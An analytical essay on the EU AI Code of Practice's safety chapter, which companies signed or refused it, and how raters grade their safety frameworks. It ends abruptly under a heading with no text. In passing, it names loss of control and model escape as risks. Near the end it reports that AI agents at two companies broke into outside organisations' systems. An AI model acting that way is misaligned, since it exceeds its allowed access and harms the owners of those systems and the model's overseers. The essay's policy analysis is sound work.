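# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a test of company safety commitments

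## What does signing the Code's safety chapter commit a company to?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary document that AI companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms can build into their products, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

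Signing the safety chapter commits a company to a good deal in its private dealings with the regulator, but to rather little in public. Whether a signature shows how seriously a company takes its own safety policy depends first on these obligations.

### The duties in the Act

The legal duties come from the Act, not the Code. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give firms that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. A company that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

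Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Article 55* adds four duties for providers of such models. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them; and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

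These are broad phrases. Article 55 contains no figure for how much testing is enough, and its only deadline for reporting an incident is "without undue delay". The Code is meant to turn such phrases into commitments that a company can follow and a regulator can check.

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in July 2024. By the European Commission's count, more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part, and the experts reviewed over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and so concern every provider. The Safety and Security chapter ("the safety chapter") corresponds to Article 55 and, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, is relevant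 only to the few companies with the most advanced models. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, called it the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects those companies to test and secure their models.

### An earlier promise

The safety chapter builds on the safety frameworks the companies already had. A safety framework is a company's written policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the promise sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework focused on severe risks. The UK government's list of the sixteen includes Meta and xAI, as well as the five companies that later signed the whole Code. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online list of the resulting documents,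 has an entry for all seven.

So having a framework is not in itself evidence that the Code had an effect. The Code adds rules on what the framework must contain and lets a regulator read it.

### The ten commitments

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments and divide each into numbered measures.

Commitment 1 covers the framework, which must describe the levels of risk ("tiers") at which the company will act and the protections it will need at each level. The framework must also estimate when the company expects to have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company must complete the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and must then follow it. It must review the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing.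 The review must record any instance in which the company departed from the framework, with the reasons. This review would be the most useful document for judging whether a company takes its framework seriously. The chapter does not require the company to send it to the AI Office unprompted, but the AI Office can ask for it.

Commitment 2 is to identify the systemic risks that a model poses. The company draws up part of the list itself, starting from broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights, and has considerable discretion there. It has no discretion over four risks, which every signatory must assess:

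- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, where a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials much easier or much worse.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- Harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

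Commitment 3 requires the company to analyse each risk by collecting background evidence, testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and severe it would be. Its testers must try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as the relevant real-world attackers would. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already passed or the company searched early and could find nobody suitable.

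The analysis continues after release. The company must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow some basic rules, the company may not retaliate against them for what they publish. It can delay publication by at most 30 business days, barring exceptional cases.

Under Commitment 4, the chapter's central commitment, a company may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment.

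The company itself decides what level of risk is "acceptable", within limits set by the chapter. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable, must refer to what the model can do, and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, for example in case its tests have underestimated the model. The chapter gives no number for a tolerable chance of disaster, so two signatories could apply different thresholds to the same test results, reach opposite decisions, and both comply with the Code. The AI Office could presumably object that a threshold is not "appropriate", since the company has to justify it, but it would have to argue each case separately.

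Commitments 5 and 6 cover safety and security mitigations. Safety mitigations, such as filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, or initially giving access only to vetted users, must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Security mitigations protect the model against theft and unauthorised access. The company chooses which attackers it means to withstand, but the minimum includes insiders and non-state hackers, defined as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The minimum does not include hostile states, although the company must also plan for any other attackers it expects. The security duties end once the company makes the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) available for public download. They also do not apply to a model that is less capable than one already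 available in that way.

Under Commitment 7, the company must write a Model Report for the AI Office that justifies in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and names the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must include the results of the relevant tests, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It must also outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. The company must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or is no riskier than one that has already passed.

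Commitment 8 requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing the management of systemic risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. The surest way to comply is to follow a model arrangement in the chapter, under which the executive who monitors risk cannot also run research or product development. The company must give these people staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a "healthy risk culture". One sign of such a culture is that the company does not punish employees who report systemic risks to the authorities. The interpretation of this commitment was still unsettled more than a year later. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a study devoted to it.

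Commitment 9 replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
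| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape by its own action | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Until the incident is resolved, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

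Commitment 10 covers records and publication. The company must keep detailed descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, in case the AI Office asks for them.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The company must send the AI Office its unredacted framework and any updates within five business days of approving them, without waiting for a request. It must also send the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the Model Report up to 15 business days later, provided it immediately sends an interim report containing the main justification.

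The public gets much less. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they can remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed.

A signatory therefore does not breach the Code merely by having no framework on its website, though it may well breach its Seoul promise to publish one. One could argue that publication is nearly always "necessary" for the most capable models, because outside researchers cannot help assess a risk they know nothing about, and the AI Office might take that view. On the wording alone, though, an outsider who finds no published framework cannot tell whether the company wrote nothing or sent a full document to Brussels.

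### What a signature changes in law

The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code, and the European Commission says the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still evaluate its most capable models, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure its systems. Signing only signals a company's "intent to adhere", as the Commission put it in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), and the company can withdraw its signature at any time.

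Following the Code is also not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the law, as Samwald and colleagues state. The Act gives more weight to harmonised standards, which are formal European technical standards. A company that meets one is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The Council of the EU (2026) notes in the recitals to a law amending the Act that codes of practice carry no such presumption and have "limited legal effect".

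Signing the Code changes how the AI Office supervises a company. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, so the Commission will focus on whether signatories adhere to it. A non-signatory must demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means". The Commission expects it to report the measures it has taken and explain why they suffice, for instance by comparing them one by one with the Code's measures. It may also face more requests for information (formal demands for documents or answers) and for access to its models.

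Signatories and non-signatories face the same maximum fines. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the grounds include infringing the Act, ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, and denying the Commission access to a model. Breaking the Code is not itself a ground, so a signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines can be fined only if it has also infringed the Act or obstructed the Commission. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. This presumably favours companies that signed and made an effort, but the article does not specify whether the commitments raise or lower the fine.

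The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. For the year in between, the Commission promised that if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and would not reproach them for violating the Act. This promise had limited value because the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, whether or not they signed.

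A company can also sign individual chapters. Article 56 of the Act expressly allows providers whose models pose no systemic risk to sign only the parts of the Code that correspond to Article 53. The Commission has also accepted xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter. A company that leaves out a chapter loses the benefits of signing for the duties in that chapter, so xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. On safety, it has made the same commitments as a company that signed the whole Code.

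## Which companies signed, which refused, and what reasons did they give?

Most of the announcements came within three weeks of the Code's publication. Kroet reports in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that companies with a general-purpose model already on the market needed to sign before 1 August 2025.

| Company | What it signed | When it announced this | Stated reason |
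|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whole Code | 11 July 2025 | The Code is a framework for complying with the Act |
| Meta | Nothing | 18 July 2025 | Legal uncertainties, and measures beyond the scope of the Act |
| Anthropic | Whole Code | 21 July 2025 | The Code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
| Google | Whole Code | 30 July 2025 | Hope that the Code will give Europeans access to secure, first-rate AI tools |
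| xAI | Safety chapter only | 31 July 2025 | Support for AI safety; objections to the rest, above all copyright |
| Amazon | Whole Code | On the Commission's first list, 1 August 2025 | None published with the list |
| Microsoft | Whole Code | On the Commission's first list, 1 August 2025 | None published with the list |

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said in July that the company would likely sign. The French developer Mistral AI was the first to commit and OpenAI the second, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Even so, Mistral had recently joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, but the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

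Kroet counted about 26 companies in the first group. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 in September. Eight companies were no longer listed, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. The eight were small firms such as Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and none developed frontier models. The Commission has not explained why they left. Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere are full signatories on both lists. Neither list includes any major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI.

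The number of signatories is not very informative about safety, because a small firm whose models pose no systemic risk can sign the safety chapter and have to do almost nothing as a result.

### Companies that signed with reservations

Google complained the most of the companies that signed the whole Code. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final Code was closer to Europe's economic goals than the early drafts. He still feared that the Act and the Code would slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe. He wrote that prompt deployment could add €1.4 trillion a year to the European economy by 2034, or 8%. He was specifically worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets (some quoted in Kroet, 2025).

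Walker's worry about trade secrets has an obvious basis, since companies send their Model Reports to the AI Office almost unredacted. His worry about approvals is harder to explain, because the safety chapter lets a company release a model without waiting for the AI Office's agreement. Google could have left out a chapter but signed the code in full, as MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) pointed out.

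OpenAI said it would sign if the AI Board approved the Code in its current form. It announced this in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, together with a European sales and partnership programme, and mentioned that EU countries were among its top markets for subscribers. Its commercial motive is the easiest to see, since a company in that position has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the regulator and to tell European governments that it follows the Code.

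Anthropic made the warmest statement, on 21 July according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It said it had long championed the values of transparency, safety and accountability. It also appealed to European growth, citing an estimate that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year by the mid-2030s, but its optimism was conditional on the EU implementing the rules "thoughtfully".

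All of these companies also had a regulatory incentive to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused and remained free to sell in Europe, so "forcing" is too strong, but a company might well have signed for the easier treatment alone.

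### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Decoder reported that he also argued the Code could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies.

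The charge of overreach is partly right. The Code adds three requirements that Article 55 of the Act does not mention: a two-day deadline for reporting an incident, free access for independent evaluators, and an outline of the company's next six months of development. The Commission's answer, that the Code creates no new obligations, is true in that nobody has to sign it, but Kaplan still had a fair reason to dislike the Code.

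Legal uncertainty is a weaker reason for refusing. Without the Code, Meta has to work out what the Act means by "adequate" cybersecurity and how much testing is enough, then persuade the AI Office that it is right. It is hard to see how a company gains certainty by relying on the Act alone, since the Act is vaguer than the Code. Kaplan could reply that the Code also has plenty of vague terms, and that signing gives the AI Office a second document to interpret.

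Kaplan did not say which measures went too far, so we can only guess at Meta's motive. Meta may have objected because it released its main models in 2025 as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The safety chapter expects a company to restrict or withdraw a model if the risks become unacceptable, but a company cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. However, the chapter's security duties end once the parameters are public, which makes compliance easier for such a company, and Mistral signed the whole code even though it also releases open-weight models.

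The companies' different business models seem a more likely explanation. OpenAI sells subscriptions to Europeans. Meta earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising and was giving its main models away, so it had less to gain from reassuring business customers that its AI met European standards. Meta has not confirmed this, and it may instead have preferred to fight the regulation politically.

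Copyright concerns cannot fully explain Meta's refusal, because it could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did two weeks later. Meta does not appear to have given a fuller explanation since. The Commission still accepts new signatures, but Meta was not on its list of signatories in September 2026.

### xAI's partial signature

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published its decision on X on 31 July 2025, just before the deadline. It said that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the safety chapter, according to Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions a clear overreach. It did not answer when Reuters asked whether it would sign the remaining chapters, and by September 2026 it had not done so.

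xAI probably wasn't just trying to avoid work, because it signed the more demanding safety chapter and declined the transparency chapter. The safety chapter requires outside testing, Model Reports and incident reports by set deadlines, while the transparency chapter comes with a ready-made form on which a company can record most of what it has to document.

Legal exposure may explain xAI's objection to the copyright chapter. A company's safety documents go mainly to the AI Office, whereas publishers and authors can sue and quote its detailed copyright promises in court. This is a guess, and Google signed the chapter despite its own complaints about copyright. xAI's objection to the transparency chapter is even less clear, since the company named no requirement in it that would harm innovation.

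### Three later pledges

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies made three more public promises about safety. These help show what Meta and xAI were willing to sign, though none is part of EU law.

| Company | EU Code | White House Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 | Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | All | No | No | Contributed |
| Anthropic | All | Yes | Yes | Yes |
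| Google | All | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | None | Yes | No | Not named |
| Microsoft | All | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | All | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Safety chapter | Yes | No | Not named |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories promised to adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to give oversight staff enough authority, to submit to outside evaluation, and to have an independent board committee review progress.

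Much of this resembles the EU's safety chapter, which also requires outside testing and senior staff with responsibility for risk. So Meta does not seem to object to these practices in themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called the pledge "a start". The two differ greatly in enforcement. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the administration had announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted this with Europe, where the Commission can fine the same companies for breaking the law.

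Meta refused to sign the EU code but signed the White House pledge, which could mean that it promises safety only where nobody can enforce the promise. Two less damning explanations also fit the facts: Meta may object specifically to European regulation, or it may have found it awkward, as an American company, to refuse the American president. xAI also signed the White House pledge, but it had already accepted safety commitments under a regulator that could fine it.

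The White House pledge has since become somewhat more definite. In December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and 31 January 2027 for internal controls and review committees. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) listed the same companies, except that SpaceX replaced xAI, which it had taken over. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, it is unknown what, if anything, would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

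A different group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Seven of them had also signed the EU Code. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and says the declaration remained open to others. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

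Developers who signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The passage on open weights is mild and seems unlikely to be why Meta did not sign. In it, developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but also the importance of preserving the benefits of open release.

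The declaration has no penalties, and the Dutch government classes it as a diplomatic statement. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but a company that ignored those standards would be breaking the underlying rules, not the declaration. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacked enforcement power.

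The Dumfries House Principles are even vaguer. They grew out of a meeting King Charles III held with AI companies in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that convenes policy discussions, published them on 4 December. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that the ten principles include making AI "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control.

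It is not entirely clear who signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to participants who contributed, rather than signatories, and adds Amazon to those five. LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles are binding, but the foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and neither source describes any penalty for ignoring them.

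## Do the choices show how serious a company's safety framework is?

The choices are only weak evidence of how serious a company's safety framework is. A framework is serious if the company would follow it even when that meant delaying or withdrawing a profitable model, and outsiders can rarely observe whether it would. Signing the Code benefited almost any company, so a signature is not very informative. Meta's refusal is somewhat more informative, but raters place its published framework within the range of the signatories' frameworks, and above xAI's.

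### Refusal as a sign of weak commitment

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, comes close to counting Meta's refusal to sign against the company. Its newsletter *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* called the Code a win for safe AI and Meta "a notable holdout". In the institute's *AI Safety Index*, an expert panel grades AI companies' safety practices. The July 2026 edition counts signing the Code as one of its 37 indicators, which implies that signing is some evidence of good practice.

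The argument for this view is that refusing to sign has a downside. A Commission spokesperson warned that companies complying by other means risk closer scrutiny, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*. A company with a good framework already does much of what the safety chapter asks, so it could sign and avoid that scrutiny with little extra work. If a company refuses anyway, one might suspect that its framework falls well short.

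In July 2025, Meta's framework left out loss of control, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, pointed this out in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). But he also wrote that Anthropic's framework did not address manipulation at all and was incomplete on cyber offence, and that no company's framework fully covered all four risks. Anthropic signed nine days after he published this, so a gap of that kind can't explain why Meta refused when the others signed. Meta has since added loss-of-control provisions without signing any part of the code. The Future of Life Institute lists these provisions among the industry's constructive attempts, although its panel judged those attempts inadequate overall.

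### Refusal as a legal or commercial objection

Kaplan's stated reasons were legal uncertainty and overreach, and some press coverage attributed the refusal to business reasons. City AM's *Meta* described a conflict between Mark Zuckerberg's open-source strategy and EU regulation, and treated the refusal as a sign of wider frustration in Silicon Valley with the pace of that regulation. It noted that more than 110 firms, including Airbus, ASML and Siemens, had asked for a two-year pause in enforcing the Act. Airbus and Siemens are not competing to build the most capable models, so their opposition can hardly be a way to hide a poor safety framework. Kroet reported that Meta had already criticised the Commission's work on general-purpose AI for stifling innovation.

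But a company can have a sincere legal objection and a weak framework at the same time. It can also use legal arguments to do as little as possible. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos (2025), predicted in an August talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, that Meta would look for easy interpretations of the law. His example was a notice on a model's download page telling people not to deploy the model in the EU, which he thought the AI Office would reject.

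Yet Campos said in the same talk that Meta was almost alone in publicly describing the scenarios it feared. Other companies referred vaguely to biological or cyber threats, which made it hard to judge whether their thresholds were sensible. Campos expected Meta to minimise its legal duties, but still thought this important part of its framework was better than what the signatories had.

### Signing as the cheap option

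Several commentators expected nearly all companies to sign, for reasons that have little to do with safety. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* predicted in July 2025 that companies would comply because the Act binds them anyway and the Code reduces their legal uncertainty. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) concluded that many companies signed, despite their protests, to avoid the risk of non-compliance or reputational damage. Papadatos noted in AI Frontiers that similar incentives had led firms to adopt earlier EU codes, such as the one on disinformation.

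Papadatos and CSET both called this incentive a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. Strictly speaking, the Code gives signatories no such presumption, but they still get simpler supervision, so the argument holds.

Companies also faced peer pressure to sign. Mistral called the rules "manageable" and said it would sign, and Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* observed that this made it much harder for larger companies to resist. The newsletter also quoted the Future Society, a policy nonprofit, complaining that providers had won "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management". If a company can set its own threshold for unacceptable risk, promising to respect it may not constrain the company much.

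But signing places real demands on a company that means to comply. The safety chapter requires estimates of how likely and how severe each harm is, and Campos said that no company published such estimates, for fear of bad publicity. He also doubted that companies would have the required security ready by mid-2026, because protecting a model from a company's own employees is much harder than protecting it from outsiders. Google's worry about its trade secrets also suggests that the Model Reports are more than a formality.

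However, these costs fall on companies that keep the promise. A company that planned to do the minimum could sign in August 2025, knowing that the Commission could not fine anyone for a year, and gain goodwill immediately. Nobody has shown that any signatory reasoned this way, but a signature alone does not rule it out.

### What xAI's partial signature adds

xAI endorsed the safety chapter while calling the copyright rules an overreach. Meta could have done the same, so one might conclude that its real objection was to the safety rules.

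This inference is mostly sound, but it is weaker than it seems. Meta never said that copyright was its reason. Kaplan complained of measures that go beyond the Act, and the safety chapter contains several. Meta also announced its refusal thirteen days before xAI's decision. It may not have known that the Commission would accept a single chapter from a developer of frontier models, since Article 56 does not expressly provide for that. But Meta could still sign the safety chapter and has not, so it probably objects to the chapter itself or to endorsing the Code at all.

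Whether a company objects to the chapter doesn't settle whether it has a good framework, as xAI's case shows. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about releasing a model, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Such a procedure is the core of Commitment 4, which xAI had signed a year earlier. xAI may have given the AI Office a better framework than the one it has published, but on the public evidence it accepted the EU's safety rules without a framework that meets their central requirement.

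### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how much a company's choice should change one's view of how serious its safety framework is. In the example, half of 200 AI companies have serious frameworks. A serious company signs the Code with probability 0.95 and a less serious one with probability 0.70, since signing is attractive to both.

Suppose 95 of 100 serious companies sign, as do 70 of 100 less serious ones. About 58% of the 165 signatories are serious, compared with 50% of all the companies, so knowing that a company signed barely helps to identify the serious ones. Of the 35 companies that refuse, only 5, or about 14%, are serious. Refusal is much stronger evidence than signing because so few serious companies refuse.

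That very unfavorable result for Meta assumes that a serious company would nearly always sign, whatever its business. Meta earns its money from advertising, gave away its main models in 2025 and was already at odds with the Commission. If a serious company in those circumstances would refuse 25% of the time and a less serious one 40%, then out of 100 companies of each kind, 25 serious and 40 less serious ones would refuse. The chance that a company that refused is serious would then be 25 out of 65, or about 38%.

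So the refusal should lower the probability that Meta's framework is serious, but perhaps only from 50% to 38%. The size of the drop depends on the ratio between the refusal rates of serious and less serious companies in Meta's position. If the two rates were equal, the refusal would not be evidence either way. Rates of 25% for serious companies and 40% for less serious ones seem more realistic to me than 5% and 30%, given how many companies disliked the Act, but only one large Western developer refused, which is too little data to settle the question.

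### How raters grade the frameworks

Two groups have graded the frameworks directly. For its July 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute collected public documents on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F in six areas. They used absolute standards and could weigh the evidence as they saw fit. One area was the safety framework, where they considered how a company identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds for them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them.

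SaferAI took a narrower and more mechanical approach. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". The standard was deliberately high, and a company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

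| Company | EU Code | Index grade for framework, July 2026 | SaferAI score for framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | All | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | All (as Google) | C | 20% |
| Meta | None | C- | 21% |
| Microsoft | All | Not graded | 18% |
| Amazon | All | Not graded | 18% |
| xAI | Safety chapter | D | 16% |
| Cohere | All | Not graded | 8% |
| Mistral | All | F | No published framework |

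SaferAI gave the six full signatories it assessed an average score of about 22%, with a median of 19%, so Meta's 21% is close to a typical signatory's score. Meta scored highest of all twelve companies on modelling how harm could occur. Stelling and colleagues attributed its narrow overall lead over Google DeepMind to more explicit commitments on this and on monitoring models after release. Meta did badly on governance, scoring 15%. xAI scored lowest of the twelve on reducing risks, at 5%, although much of the chapter it signed is about reducing them.

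Anthropic and OpenAI, which score highest, both signed the whole Code, but so did Cohere and Mistral, which score lowest. Signing cannot have caused Anthropic's score, which is for a framework from May 2025, before the final Code existed. Mistral had also promised in Seoul to publish a framework. It may have sent one to the AI Office, if any of its models poses systemic risk, but the public cannot tell from its signature whether it did.

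The Index's overall rankings support the same conclusion. In December 2025 xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth, both with a D. By July 2026 Meta had risen to fourth with a D+ and xAI had fallen to seventh with an F, though neither had changed its position on the Code. Some of xAI's fall may come from its failure to answer the survey, for the first time since the Index began, and from two new indicators on incidents and military use. Even so, the two companies' July 2025 decisions on the Code were a poor guide to how they would compare a year later.

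Counting the signature as an indicator makes little difference to these results. It is one of ten indicators in the area on information sharing, not the one on frameworks. If reviewers weighed everything equally, it would count for one sixtieth of the overall grade, or at most 0.07 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. Meta finished 0.67 points ahead of xAI, a gap about ten times as large.

The best evidence that non-signatories are less serious comes from three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, whose frameworks the Index graded D-, D- and F. With them included, the four companies that signed nothing average about 0.8 points for their frameworks, compared with 1.75 for the four full signatories in the Index. However, none of the three has published a full framework, and the Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to the regulatory environment in China.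 Without them, Meta is the only non-signatory left. Even if Meta had come last among the six Western companies in the Index, that would happen by chance one time in six.

The two sets of ratings also overlap, because the Index uses SaferAI's indicators for frameworks and draws on the evidence SaferAI collected, though its own panel does the scoring. Its evidence sheets, such as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), show the Code's measures beside extracts from the companies' frameworks. The institute told reviewers in 2026 to treat such comparisons only as context, but the reviewers could still see the Code's measures when they graded.

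Both raters favour the Code. Papadatos, who co-wrote the SaferAI study, gave feedback on the drafts and called the result "a massive step in the right direction". SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. A bias towards regulation would presumably lower Meta's score and raise the signatories' scores, so it can't explain why Meta scored as well as it did.

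A more serious problem is that both raters depend mostly on what companies choose to publish. Stelling and colleagues warn that their method may overrate a company that writes detailed commitments but ignores them, and underrate one that does more than it discloses. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had all signed the safety chapter, but the Future of Life Institute found that their leaders' reassuring public statements diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The institute called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

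## Have the companies acted as the safety chapter requires since 2025?

The companies' record is mixed. Five of the seven have published fuller safety frameworks, but four of those five have weakened their promises to pause development. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, broke into the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI also filed no formal report on at least one other incident. By early December the Commission had questioned both companies but had not opened formal proceedings against either. The unredacted frameworks and Model Reports would largely settle whether the companies have complied, but they are confidential.

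### What the companies now publish

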